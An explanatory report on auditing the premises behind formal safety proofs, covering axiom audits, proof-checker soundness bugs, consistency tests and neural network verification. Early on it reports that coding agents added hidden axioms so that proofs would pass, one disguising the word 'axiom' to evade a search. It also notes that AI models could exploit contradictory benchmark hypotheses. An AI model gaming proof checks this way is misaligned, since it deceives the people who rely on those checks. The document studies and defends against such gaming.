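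The rule is useful because AI models do add axioms to get a proof accepted. Xin and colleagues cite the FormalQualBench benchmark, on which the coding agents Codex and OpenCode submitted proofs that compiled only because of such workarounds. One built the word "axiom" out of "ax" and "iom" so that a search of the file wouldn't find it. The axiom audit still detects the added axiom, because it checks what the proof depends on rather than the text of the file.

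A short list of axioms also has to be fixed before anyone sees the proof. Kang and Kim make the general point that if people could choose the formal system after the statement, they could pick one that proves whatever they like. In a safety case, AXLE's rule means "people stand still" can't be an axiom, so the author has to write it as a hypothesis.

Lean lets users write programs that construct proofs, and such a program can insert a theorem directly into Lean's memory with the usual check switched off. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that `verify_proof` relies on the assumption that nobody has done this. In their demonstration, it accepts a "proof" of `False`, which a tool that rechecks everything from the start would reject.

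They also ran 1,000 real requests through `verify_proof` and two stricter tools, Comparator and SafeVerify. Comparator reached a verdict on 938 requests and agreed with `verify_proof` every time. This is weaker evidence than 938 matches suggest, because `verify_proof` and Comparator both rejected 880 of those requests and accepted only 58. If one in 20 of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepts were bad, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 58. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that `verify_proof` accepted, but those turned out to be false alarms about the names of helper functions.

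Speed is the main reason to prefer `verify_proof`. It typically took about one second per request, compared with 96 seconds for Comparator. The difference matters to a company that checks millions of proofs, but a team with a dozen safety theorems can easily wait for Comparator, which is stricter.

Koomullil's system allows additional axioms if the author declares them. It accepts a proof only if Lean accepts it and the audit finds no axioms beyond the three standard ones and those declared for that proof. An outsider can repeat the audit in about a second on an ordinary laptop, without access to the language model.

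Koomullil audited 46 theorems and definitions. Of these, 17 use no axioms at all, not even the standard three. The other 29 rest on the standard axioms, in some cases with declared assumptions added. There are ten such assumptions altogether: three pieces of mathematics, two about cryptography and sampling software, and five lasting judgements that Koomullil doesn't expect anyone to prove:

- The system correctly identifies which rewordings of a text keep its meaning.
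- A model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim.
- Splitting an answer into separate claims preserves its content.
- The confidence score for a step of reasoning doesn't overstate the chance that the step is right.
- Repeated samples from a model are independent and come from the same distribution.

Kang and Kim criticise the last kind of premise in this list. They call a derivation a "mere derivation" if it works only by treating a global assumption about the data, such as independent samples, as an axiom. A reviewer can use Koomullil's declaration to see which theorems have this problem, but the declaration doesn't remove it.

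The 17 results without axioms include the proofs about AI agents' actions. Those proofs relied on an incomplete definition of a safe action, so the 17 results aren't necessarily the most trustworthy.

Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, takes a different approach to premises that come from observations. In Ren's system, EG-VAR, a language model answers questions about a table of data and has to prove its answer in Lean. It works roughly as follows:

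1. The model asks a tool to look something up, such as the value in a particular cell.
2. Ordinary software runs the tool, records the result and adds an axiom stating what the tool found.
3. The model proposes a proof that uses these axioms. It can't add axioms of its own.
4. Lean checks the proof. If no proof succeeds, the system declines to answer.

The proof also needs rules, which Ren calls lifts, that connect the contents of a cell to a fact about the world. For example, a lift might connect a cell containing the word "alabama" to the claim that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV. Someone has to audit the lifts once for each table, after which Lean accepts them as axioms.

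Ren's main theorem is that every observation axiom behind a verified answer has a recorded tool run. All the other axioms come from Lean, EG-VAR's fixed library or the audited lifts. The theorem applies only if the proof file contains no axioms from anywhere else. A separate script can check this, but it doesn't run when the system produces an answer, so an auditor has to run it afterwards.

The recorded run shows what the table contained, but the table may be wrong. In one test, Ren changed entries to contradict well-known facts, such as by giving Italy a GDP of $50. EG-VAR followed the altered table in all 20 cases, as intended, while a model with the same tools but no proof requirement did so in 16. The guarantee also doesn't cover a wrong lift or a wrong translation of the question. When translating 120 questions into formal versions, Claude Sonnet made errors in about four (3.3%) and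 Claude Opus in about two (1.7%).

The robot's developers could use the same idea for their test data. A log could support an axiom stating that the slowest of 4,000 stops took 0.31 s. But the theorem needs every future delay to be at most 0.4 s, and the step from the log to that premise would be a lift. Assurance 2.0 also separates a measured claim from a useful one.

| System | Axioms it allows beyond Lean's three | What people still have to check |
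|---|---|---|
| AXLE, from Xin and colleagues | None | Hypotheses, definitions in the user's file, deliberate attacks on Lean's memory |
| Koomullil's certificates | Any that the author declares by name | Evidence for each declared assumption, definitions |
| EG-VAR, from Ren | Recorded observations, audited lifts and a fixed library | The data, the lifts, the translation of the question |

The evidence for all three comes from their own developers. The papers on AXLE and Koomullil's system are preprints, and Ren's was accepted at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Nobody outside the teams seems to have published a replication. The AXLE comparison would be particularly hard to repeat because it used the company's private traffic.

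For the robot, it makes sense to apply AXLE's rule to the theorems and record observations in the register. Six premises are few enough to write out as hypotheses, and a reviewer can then treat any axiom beyond the standard three as a mistake.

### Assumptions in verified programs

Engineers often prove properties of software with a program verifier, which takes code annotated with its requirements and tries to prove automatically that the code meets them. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a condition without proof, much like an axiom. If the robot's controller were written in Dafny, someone could assume that the measured speed is never below the true speed, and the verifier would use this from that point in the code on.

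The command `dafny audit` lists such assumptions across a program. It also lists functions that have a stated guarantee but no code for the verifier to check, and functions in other programming languages whose guarantees Dafny accepts without proof. The report gives the location of each item and suggests a remedy, such as supplying a proof or testing the outside code. Ordinary preconditions, which serve as hypotheses, aren't in the report because Dafny requires them to be proved at every call within the program.

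A verifier's result can also depend on assumptions that the programmer never wrote. Some verifiers treat whole numbers as unlimited, although a computer stores them in a fixed number of bits. Suppose the robot's controller stores speeds in millimetres per second and calculates the braking distance with signed 16-bit numbers, which can't exceed 32,767. At 1,500 mm/s, the square of the speed is 2,250,000. The stored value wraps round to 21,776, and the controller calculates a braking distance of about 7 mm when the robot needs 750 mm. A verifier that ignores overflow would not detect this error.

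*Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) proposes that verifiers write assumptions like this into the program. Each check in the code is then marked with whether a verifier has proved it and what the proof assumed. A testing tool can skip the fully proved checks and concentrate on the others. It would test the robot's braking calculation at high speeds first, because that calculation was verified only on the assumption that no number overflows. In later work the three researchers combined a verifier and a test generator this way, and reported that it cut testing time by up to about half. This is a good argument for attaching assumptions to the exact lines they affect, because a general note that "the verifier ignores overflow" wouldn't help the tool choose its tests.

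The best-known list of assumptions behind a verified program is probably the one for seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof in Isabelle. Its developers publish what the proof takes for granted:

- The hardware works as its manufacturer specifies.
- The short sections written in assembly language are correct.
- The start-up code puts the system into the right initial state.
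- The software manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trustworthy.

On some processors, a further proof connects the source code to the compiled program, so the developers don't have to trust the compiler. Most of the list, however, concerns whether the model matches the machine, which an axiom audit can't check. People wrote the list in plain English, and other teams have to do the same for their own proofs.

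### The proof checker as a premise

All of these audits assume that the proof assistant works. Lean limits the risk of accepting a false theorem by having a small program, the kernel, check every proof step, so errors elsewhere in Lean shouldn't make a false theorem pass. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to establish its theorem.

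Between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed five faults that made it possible to prove `False`, and therefore anything else. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The developers pointed out that such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, and that Comparator wasn't affected.

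The fault in the next release was more serious because it also affected Comparator. According to skybrian's excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture is an unsolved problem about halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file contained no `sorry` but exploited a fault in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed it on 28 July, an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported a simpler version.

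Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed the three faults that OpenAI had reported. Exploiting any of them required a deliberately constructed input. According to Lean (2026), they matter when people check proofs from an untrusted source, not when a team only checks its own. That is reassuring for a team that writes its proofs by hand, but a team that asks an AI agent for proofs should probably treat those proofs as untrusted, given the workarounds on FormalQualBench.

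Developers who want a second checker can choose from several, including nanoda, which is written in the language Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself. As Lean (2026) notes, disagreements between independent kernels expose faults that neither would catch alone. The recent faults show how much a second checker helps:

| Fixed in | Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | A malicious program could interfere with the kernel from within the same process | Comparator unaffected |
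| 4.32.2 | The kernel skipped a check on some complicated data types | nanoda didn't have this fault, but Kumar's proof exploited a different one in nanoda |
| 4.34.0 | The answer to a comparison could depend on which comparisons came before it | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.34.0 | The kernel failed to reject some malformed expressions | nanoda accepted the bad proof too; the developers believe lean4lean wouldn't |
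| 4.34.0 | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory, on machines with at least 18 GB free | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime software unaffected |

A second checker is very good protection against accidents, because two separately written programs are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same proof, but it is weaker against someone who is trying to cheat. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts how Kumar's file got past both Lean and nanoda by using a separate fault in each. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.2 therefore advise anyone checking potentially dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well. The best choice of second checker depends on the fault. For the memory fault, lean4lean would be a poor choice because it runs on the same underlying software as Lean, but for the malformed expressions it was probably better than nanoda.

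The trusted base includes more than the checkers. Lean can use the GMP library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and Lean 4.34.0 requires a recent version of GMP because bugs in older versions could, in rare cases, make Lean accept something false.

A kernel fault is still unlikely to be the reason the warehouse robot hits someone. The robot's theorem needs only simple algebra that an engineer can check by hand, and the premise about people standing still is far more doubtful. The developers can cover the proof checker with a single register entry that lists the version of Lean they used, the second checker that accepted the proof, and an instruction to run both again whenever Lean's developers announce a soundness fix.

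## Testing whether the premises can all be true together

The theorem `robot_stops` has six hypotheses, and an axiom audit would not detect a contradiction among them. The theorem covers only cases in which all six hold. If there are no such cases, the theorem is true whatever its conclusion is, and its proof, though valid, is vacuous and provides no evidence about the robot.

In classical logic, contradictory premises prove anything. Suppose that someone's premises imply both A and not A. They can then prove any other statement B in two steps:

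1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. A is also false, so the true part of "A or B" must be B.

B could be "the robot stops before it touches a person" or "the robot never stops". A proof checker would accept a proof of either one, because every step is correct.

### Three premises about an aisle

Suppose the developers extend the safety case to the warehouse's longest aisle, and three people each contribute a premise. The building manager writes that the aisle is at least 60 m long. The logistics manager writes that each crossing takes at most 35 s, and the control engineer writes that the robot's speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s. Any two of these can be true together:

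| Premises that hold | What follows for the third |
|---|---|
| Length and time | The average speed is at least 60 / 35, or about 1.71 m/s |
| Length and speed | The crossing takes at least 60 / 1.5 = 40 s |
| Time and speed | The aisle is at most 35 × 1.5 = 52.5 m long |

All three can't be true, but a reviewer who compared the premises in pairs would find nothing wrong. In Lean, they are enough to prove that 1 = 2:

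```lean
theorem aisle_anything
    (L T v : ℝ)
    (h_length : 60 ≤ L)
    (h_time   : T ≤ 35)
    (h_fwd    : 0 ≤ v)
    (h_speed  : v ≤ 1.5)
    (h_cross  : L = v * T) :
    1 = 2 := by
  exfalso
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg h_fwd (sub_nonneg.mpr h_time)]
```

`L` is the aisle's length, `T` is the crossing time and `v` is the average speed. The command `exfalso` replaces the goal with `False`, and the last line derives `False` from the hypotheses, so the same two lines would prove any other conclusion.

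As long as the premises are hypotheses, nobody can use `aisle_anything`, because nobody can prove all five. If they were axioms, any later theorem that relied on them might be vacuous.

Mistakes like this are common. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes a report by Beer and colleagues on hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20% of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs. The cause was always a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment.

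Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked about 10,000 mathematics problems written in Lean, many of them variants of each other. Their programs proved that 398 had serious faults, counting contradictory hypotheses, false statements and unsound axioms together. In one problem about the smallest period of a sequence, the hypotheses required that no smaller number was a period. Lean could easily prove that a smaller number was a period, presumably because every sequence matches itself after a shift of zero. An AI model could use this contradiction to "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics.

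### Finding one case in which every premise holds

The most direct test is to describe a single case in which every premise is true, since contradictory premises have no such case. For `robot_stops`, the case could be a robot at full speed with a delay of 0.3 s, a deceleration of 2.0 m/s², and a person standing still 3.0 m away. Lean can check it:

```lean
example : ∃ v t a d w : ℝ,
    0 ≤ v ∧ v ≤ 1.5 ∧ t ≤ 0.4 ∧ 1.5 ≤ a ∧ 2.0 ≤ d ∧ w = 0 :=
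  ⟨1.5, 0.3, 2.0, 3.0, 0, by norm_num⟩
```

For more complicated premises, a program called a model finder can search for a case in which they are all true. Logicians call such a case a "model", which is different from an engineer's model of a system.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, used a model finder called mace4 to check whether the assumptions behind his proofs about compilers contradicted each other. Compilers are programs that turn source code into something a computer can run. An attacker can corrupt a compiler so that it inserts malicious code into other programs, including new versions of itself, and reading the source code won't reveal the attack. Wheeler's defence is to rebuild the compiler in two stages, starting with a different compiler that one trusts, and compare the result with the original bit by bit. He proved three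 theorems about when this works.

By default, mace4 starts with a world of two objects, numbered 0 and 1. It tries to assign an object to every name in the assumptions, an output to every function, and "true" or "false" to every property. If no assignment satisfies the assumptions, it adds an object and tries again. For each of Wheeler's proofs, two objects were enough.

In the models it found, the trusted compiler, the source code and the computer's environment are all object 0, and compiling anything produces object 0. Wheeler calls these models trivial but points out that any model, however trivial, shows that the assumptions are consistent. But a model in which a compiler is the same thing as its source code is no evidence that the assumptions are realistic. Wheeler's evidence for that came from people who reviewed the assumptions and from trials with four compilers.

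The robot's premises also have a trivial model, in which the robot is always parked. If the premises held only in that model, they would be consistent, but the safety case would be useless. A team can learn more by choosing a case from ordinary operation, such as a robot moving at full speed with a full load.

An unrealistic model can also reveal a missing premise. `robot_stops` sets no lower limit on the delay, so a model finder could return a delay of −5 seconds, which would mean the brakes act before the network detects anyone. This omission is harmless because a shorter delay only shortens the stopping distance, but other missing premises might not be.

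Sometimes it is hard to construct a case in which all the premises hold, whether by hand or by machine. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes a Lean proof in geometry that takes results from the literature as unproved inputs. If one of them is false as written in Lean, nobody can prove it, and the main theorems are vacuous. It's also possible that nothing satisfies the definitions. Constructing known examples of the geometric objects in Lean would rule out this second problem. The team hasn't done this, but it has proved some of the inputs in Lean and spot-checked others. Proving an input removes it from the list of premises, but the theorems would still be vacuous if no objects satisfied the definitions.

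### Narrowing down a contradiction

If the premises do conflict, the developers need to know which ones are responsible. They can give the premises to a solver, a program that tries to determine whether a list of statements can all be true together. This version of the aisle example also includes the braking premise:

```lisp
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const L Real)
(declare-const T Real)
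(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const a Real)
(assert (>= v 0))
(assert (= L (* v T)))
(assert (! (>= L 60)  :named aisle_length))
(assert (! (<= T 35)  :named crossing_time))
(assert (! (<= v 1.5) :named speed_cap))
(assert (! (>= a 1.5) :named braking))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The command `check-sat` checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, `get-unsat-core` returns the names of a set of premises that conflict, called an unsatisfiable core. Solvers don't usually return a minimal core, as Tomb and Joshi (2025) warn in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, so the list might include `braking` even if it has nothing to do with the conflict.

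The developers can shorten the list by removing one premise at a time and rerunning the solver. The other premises still conflict without `braking`, so the developers leave it out. The conflict disappears without `aisle_length`, so they put it back. The same happens with `crossing_time` and `speed_cap`, which leaves three premises that are all needed for the contradiction. The register might also contain a separate conflict between only two premises, so the developers should test the whole register again after fixing this one.

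*An Impossible Asylum* (2021) describes a similar search, in which logicians using a theorem prover called Vampire found that the hypotheses of a logic puzzle were contradictory. With a little trial and error, they narrowed the conflict to six of the hypotheses.

The solver can't identify which premise the developers should change. Raising the speed cap to 1.71 m/s would increase the stopping distance from 1.35 m to about 1.67 m and use up half the safety margin, so it would be safer to allow more time. Allowing 40 s is enough only if the robot travels at its top speed for the whole crossing, so 45 s would be more realistic.

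### Replacing the goal

Automated provers often assume the goal is false and look for a contradiction. If the premises contradict each other, the prover can succeed without using the goal. One can detect this by replacing the goal with an arbitrary statement and checking whether the same proof still works.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use this test on mathematics that AI agents have translated into Lean from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), published by the US standards institute NIST. A program replaces the goal with a meaningless statement called `VacQ`. If the proof still compiles, the hypotheses are probably contradictory.

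The test was inspired by DLMF entry 7.13.5, which concerns the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral, meaning the complex numbers at which it equals zero. Infinitely many zeros have positive real and imaginary parts. The DLMF arranges them by absolute value, which is their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed that their real parts keep increasing, and also that the list includes every zero of this kind. These assumptions conflict:

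1. Zeros far down the list lie closer and closer to the real axis, so their imaginary parts approach 0.
2. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero. There are therefore zeros with real parts as close to 0 as one likes.
3. One of these has a smaller real part than the first zero on the list. A complete list must include it, but a list with increasing real parts can't.

The AI models that checked the Lean statement against the DLMF judged it faithful, and so did every other method that Mei and Douglas compared. Lean also accepted the proof. The goal-replacement test catches the error, but this isn't independent evidence that the test works well, because a review of the proof had already found the contradiction.

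On three other datasets, Mei and Douglas's vacuity checks flagged 39 statements, and 21 of those were false alarms. Two of the datasets had no complete proofs, so the program couldn't replace their goals and only looked for theorems with suspiciously easy proofs. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well goal replacement works.

The test can also miss contradictory hypotheses that a particular proof doesn't use. If someone added the three aisle premises to `robot_stops`, the proof's algebra about stopping distances would still depend on the original goal. The proof would therefore fail once the goal was replaced, and the theorem would pass the test. It is better to also have a prover try to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone.

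A theorem can be empty even if its hypotheses are consistent. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of graduate algebra problems translated by AI models, lists several such patterns that Lean accepts. In some translations the conclusion is `True`. In others a central concept is defined as `True`, which is harder to notice from the theorem itself. If the robot's developers defined "safe" this way, they could prove that any robot is safe.

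### Warnings from program and hardware verifiers

Program verifiers can check for contradictory premises automatically. *Rule Sanity Checks*, from the documentation for Certora's tool for verifying blockchain programs, gives the example of a rule that assumes a number is both greater than 2 and less than 1. The rule passes whatever the program does, so the tool has a check that flags it.

Contradictions can also depend on the input. In an example from Tomb and Joshi, a Dafny program relies on an unfinished search function that is stated to return a position strictly between two given positions. This is possible for positions 0 and 5, but the program uses positions 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny then verifies the false claim that a list containing only 42 and 43 has a 45 in it. Finding one case in which the guarantee holds wouldn't reveal this problem, so a team also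 needs to test the premises with the inputs that the program uses.

An older method, available in several verifiers, is to insert the statement `assert false` at various points in a program. If the verifier can prove it, either the assumptions conflict or the program can never reach that point. Tomb and Joshi instead label every goal, assumption and line of code, then look at which labels appear in the solver's core:

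| Missing from the core | What it means |
|---|---|
| The goal | The proof is vacuous |
| An assumption | The proof doesn't need it |
| A line of code | The program never reaches it, or the specification doesn't constrain it |

The last row automates what Fonseca and colleagues did when they disabled part of IronFleet and found that its proof still passed. The second row can help correct a dependency table, because developers can remove a listed dependency if a solver can prove the robot's distance claim without that premise. The core may contain more than the proof needs, so this method can miss a vacuous proof, but a goal missing from the core is a reliable warning. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) describes the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, which users have to turn on to get this warning.

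Hardware engineers often prove properties that have a trigger, such as "whenever the network detects a person, the brakes act within 0.4 s". If the model of the warehouse contains no people, this property is true even if the robot has no brakes. *FCP* (2026), which describes a way to verify the output of language models, therefore includes a search for a run in which the trigger occurs. The search either finds such a run or proves that none exists, and in the second case the property counts as vacuous.

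It also checks for states the system can reach in which no possible input satisfies the assumptions. The aisle premises lead to such a state. A test covering only the first 30 seconds of a crossing would find no contradiction, but after 35 seconds the robot has travelled at most 52.5 m, and nothing that happens next can make all three premises true.

*FCP* also shows a risk of combining premises. It compares several formal versions of the same requirement to see whether they conflict. The system used to pool their assumptions, and its only false assurances at that time arose because an assumption from one version hid a conflict with another. The robot's developers should test all their premises together for consistency, but prove each claim using only the premises it needs, so that a mistake about the aisle can't affect the proof about stopping distances.

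### Contradictions between sentences

Most premises in a safety case are ordinary sentences, which a solver can't use directly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* first splits each one into an object, a property and an environment, as with the two sentences about brakes. Murugesan and colleagues tested this method on a safety and security case for ArduCopter, open-source software for flying drones.

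Their tool converts the claims into logical rules for a reasoning program called s(CASP). People then have to write further rules about which properties are incompatible, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks". For the warehouse, a rule might be:

```prolog
:- free_of_people(Place, Period), people_work_in(Place, Period).
```

A constraint can forbid any place from being both free of people and occupied in the same period. If one claim is that the long aisle is free of people at night and another is that cleaners work there at night, s(CASP) can report the conflict and show which claims caused it.

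In the ArduCopter case, s(CASP) reported violations of the consistency rules. A separate rule required every assessment to be complete, and s(CASP) found that the case didn't record the security assessment as complete. Reviewers need to know about this gap too, even though it isn't a contradiction. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* gives examples but no counts, and doesn't compare the tool with human reviewers, so it is unclear how many problems people would have missed.

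The translation can lose important details. If one author writes "at night" and another "after 10 p.m.", the rule about cleaners won't apply unless someone records that the two periods overlap. The aisle contradiction would also be easy to lose, because its claims concern the length of an aisle, the duration of a crossing and the speed of a robot, and no two of these properties are incompatible. Someone would have to include the numbers and the rule that distance equals speed multiplied by time.

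Contradictions in the evidence can also be lost when someone translates it for s(CASP). Murugesan and colleagues discuss an argument that a student called Tim is a safe driver, partly because he has never had an accident. A testimonial praises his driving but also mentions a minor accident. If the person entering the evidence records only "testimonials support Tim's driving", s(CASP) cannot detect the contradiction. Language models can help to fill in the objects and properties, but Murugesan and colleagues describe this support as limited. People should therefore compare the translated claims with the original sentences before they trust a result that shows no contradiction.

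### What the tests can't settle

When Lean confirms a case in which the robot's premises hold, this shows only that the premises add no contradiction to Lean's logical theory. If that theory were inconsistent, Lean could also "confirm" a case for the aisle.

Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can rule out an inconsistency in the theory with a proof in that same theory. A proof in a stronger theory might rule it out, but Kang and Kim point out that someone then has to prove the stronger theory consistent, and so on without end. In practice, the premises about an aisle are much more likely to be wrong than the theory is to be inconsistent, because only a few people have read them.

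It can also be impossible to test the premises for contradictions. A set of premises is contradictory exactly when the background theory proves that at least one of them is false. A program that could always tell whether premises are contradictory could therefore determine what the theory can prove, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic. Kang and Kim prove that guiding the search for a proof with a better AI model doesn't remove this limit. Any search that always stops will give up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. So a solver that runs out of time hasn't shown that the premises are consistent.

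Model finders have a similar problem because some consistent premises hold only in an infinite world. Suppose a premise is that every entry in the robot's log has a later entry, where "later" has its usual meaning. No finite log satisfies this, so mace4 would keep adding objects until it reached its limit.

The robot's numerical premises avoid these difficulties because they are equations and inequalities between real numbers that use only addition and multiplication. The logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that always determines whether a set of such equations and inequalities has a solution.

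Consistent premises can still be false. If the developers allow 45 s for each crossing, the aisle premises no longer conflict, but a robot that waits 20 s for a pedestrian will still take longer than 45 s. The premise that people stand still is also consistent with everything else in the register, but probably false. Finding a contradiction proves that at least one premise is wrong, but the developers still need evidence for each premise even if they find none.

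## What a proof about a neural network establishes

One premise in the robot's register is that the network detects every person in the path at 2.0 m or more. The evidence is 3,000 test approaches. Because the network is learned, it has no written rules for an engineer to check. But once trained, it is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and programs called verifiers can prove some statements about it.

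### Preconditions and postconditions

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into another list, such as a score for each kind of object. It does this in layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a step that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. Many networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

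The developer states a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The question is whether every input that satisfies the precondition gives an output that satisfies the postcondition. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample instead. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write this as:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

N is the network, P is the precondition and Q is the negation of the desired postcondition. The verifier looks for an input x that satisfies P and whose output N(x) satisfies Q. If it finds one, the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also return "unknown" or run out of time.

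### Bounds for a network with three ReLUs

One of Bollig's examples is a network that outputs the larger of two numbers:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds however much x₁ exceeds it.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two route planners. Each requests a speed between 0 and 1 m/s, and the network outputs the faster request. The developers want to prove that the output never exceeds the 1.5 m/s cap. This is true because neither request exceeds 1 m/s.

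The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could have:

| Term | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| x₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −x₂ | −1 to 0 | 0 |

Adding the first two ranges and subtracting the third gives an output between 0 and 2 m/s. The verifier can't rule out a speed above 1.5 m/s, so it returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the terms as independent. An output of 2 would require x₂ to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

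Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges helps. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. Either way the output is at most 1.5 m/s, which proves the property.

A linear bound proves it without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most:

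(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This works better than intervals because x₂ partly cancels out. But if the cap were 1.2 m/s, the linear bound would also give "unknown".

### Exact and approximate methods

Interval and linear bounds are approximate, so they can fail to prove a true property, but a correct implementation never proves a false one.

Given enough time, an exact method can determine whether any property holds by considering separately the cases where each ReLU's input is positive or negative. In the example, the output is exactly x₁ if x₁ is at least x₂, and exactly x₂ otherwise. Both are at most 1 m/s, so this proves the tightest possible bound. Splitting the range of x₂ into equal parts and using intervals would never prove this bound, since n parts give a bound of 1 + 1/n.

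The drawback is that a network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The best tools use "branch and bound", which tries a fast approximate bound first and splits a case only if the bound is inconclusive. This often eliminates huge numbers of cases at once.

No known method avoids the explosion for every network, because the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a counterexample is easy to confirm given the right hint, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this feature. Here, the hint is which ReLUs have positive inputs. Once these are specified, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly find a counterexample that fits the hint, if one exists.

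One can show the second part by turning logic puzzles into networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks built from a puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true together. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can represent this condition:

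ReLU(c − a − b)

A neural network can represent the 3-SAT condition "A or B or not C" with a unit that equals 1 only when A and B are false and C is true, the only case that breaks the condition. The network's first output can then be 1 minus the number of broken conditions. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. An exact verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

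NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs about a particular network.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

The annual neural network verification competition gives a good idea of what is practical. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 results cover 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

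The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers created it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551.

The 94% is a little flattering. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences, in which the networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080. Without that set, its share is 91%. The results also vary a lot between sets:

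| Problem set | Network | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding aircraft collisions, 13,000 parameters | Limits on the advice over ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Yolo | Simplified object detector | Still finds the object after small pixel changes | 66 of 72 |
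| Challenging Certified Training | Image classifiers trained to resist small changes | Same label after small pixel changes | 38 of 60 |
| ViT | Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | Classifiers with mostly two-valued weights, about 1 to 2 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

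The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the properties to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. To make verification manageable, the ViT set uses networks with only two or three layers and a simpler substitute for one standard operation. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

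### FEARL

These tools are far from able to verify large models that control robots. FEARL, a design that Corsi and colleagues published in June 2026, therefore leaves the large model unverified and gives the final decision to a small network.

The large part, called the Controller, receives camera images and instructions in ordinary language and summarises them as a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The small part, called the Safety module, receives this list and readings from simple sensors, and chooses the robot's action. The Safety module has two layers of 32 units, which is small enough to verify.

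In an indoor navigation task, for example, the sensor is a laser scanner that measures distances along 11 rays. One of the five properties is that the robot must not choose "forward" if the three middle rays all read 0.2 m or less. The verifier checks this for every list of numbers the Controller could send, so the property doesn't depend on whether the Controller has interpreted the scene correctly.

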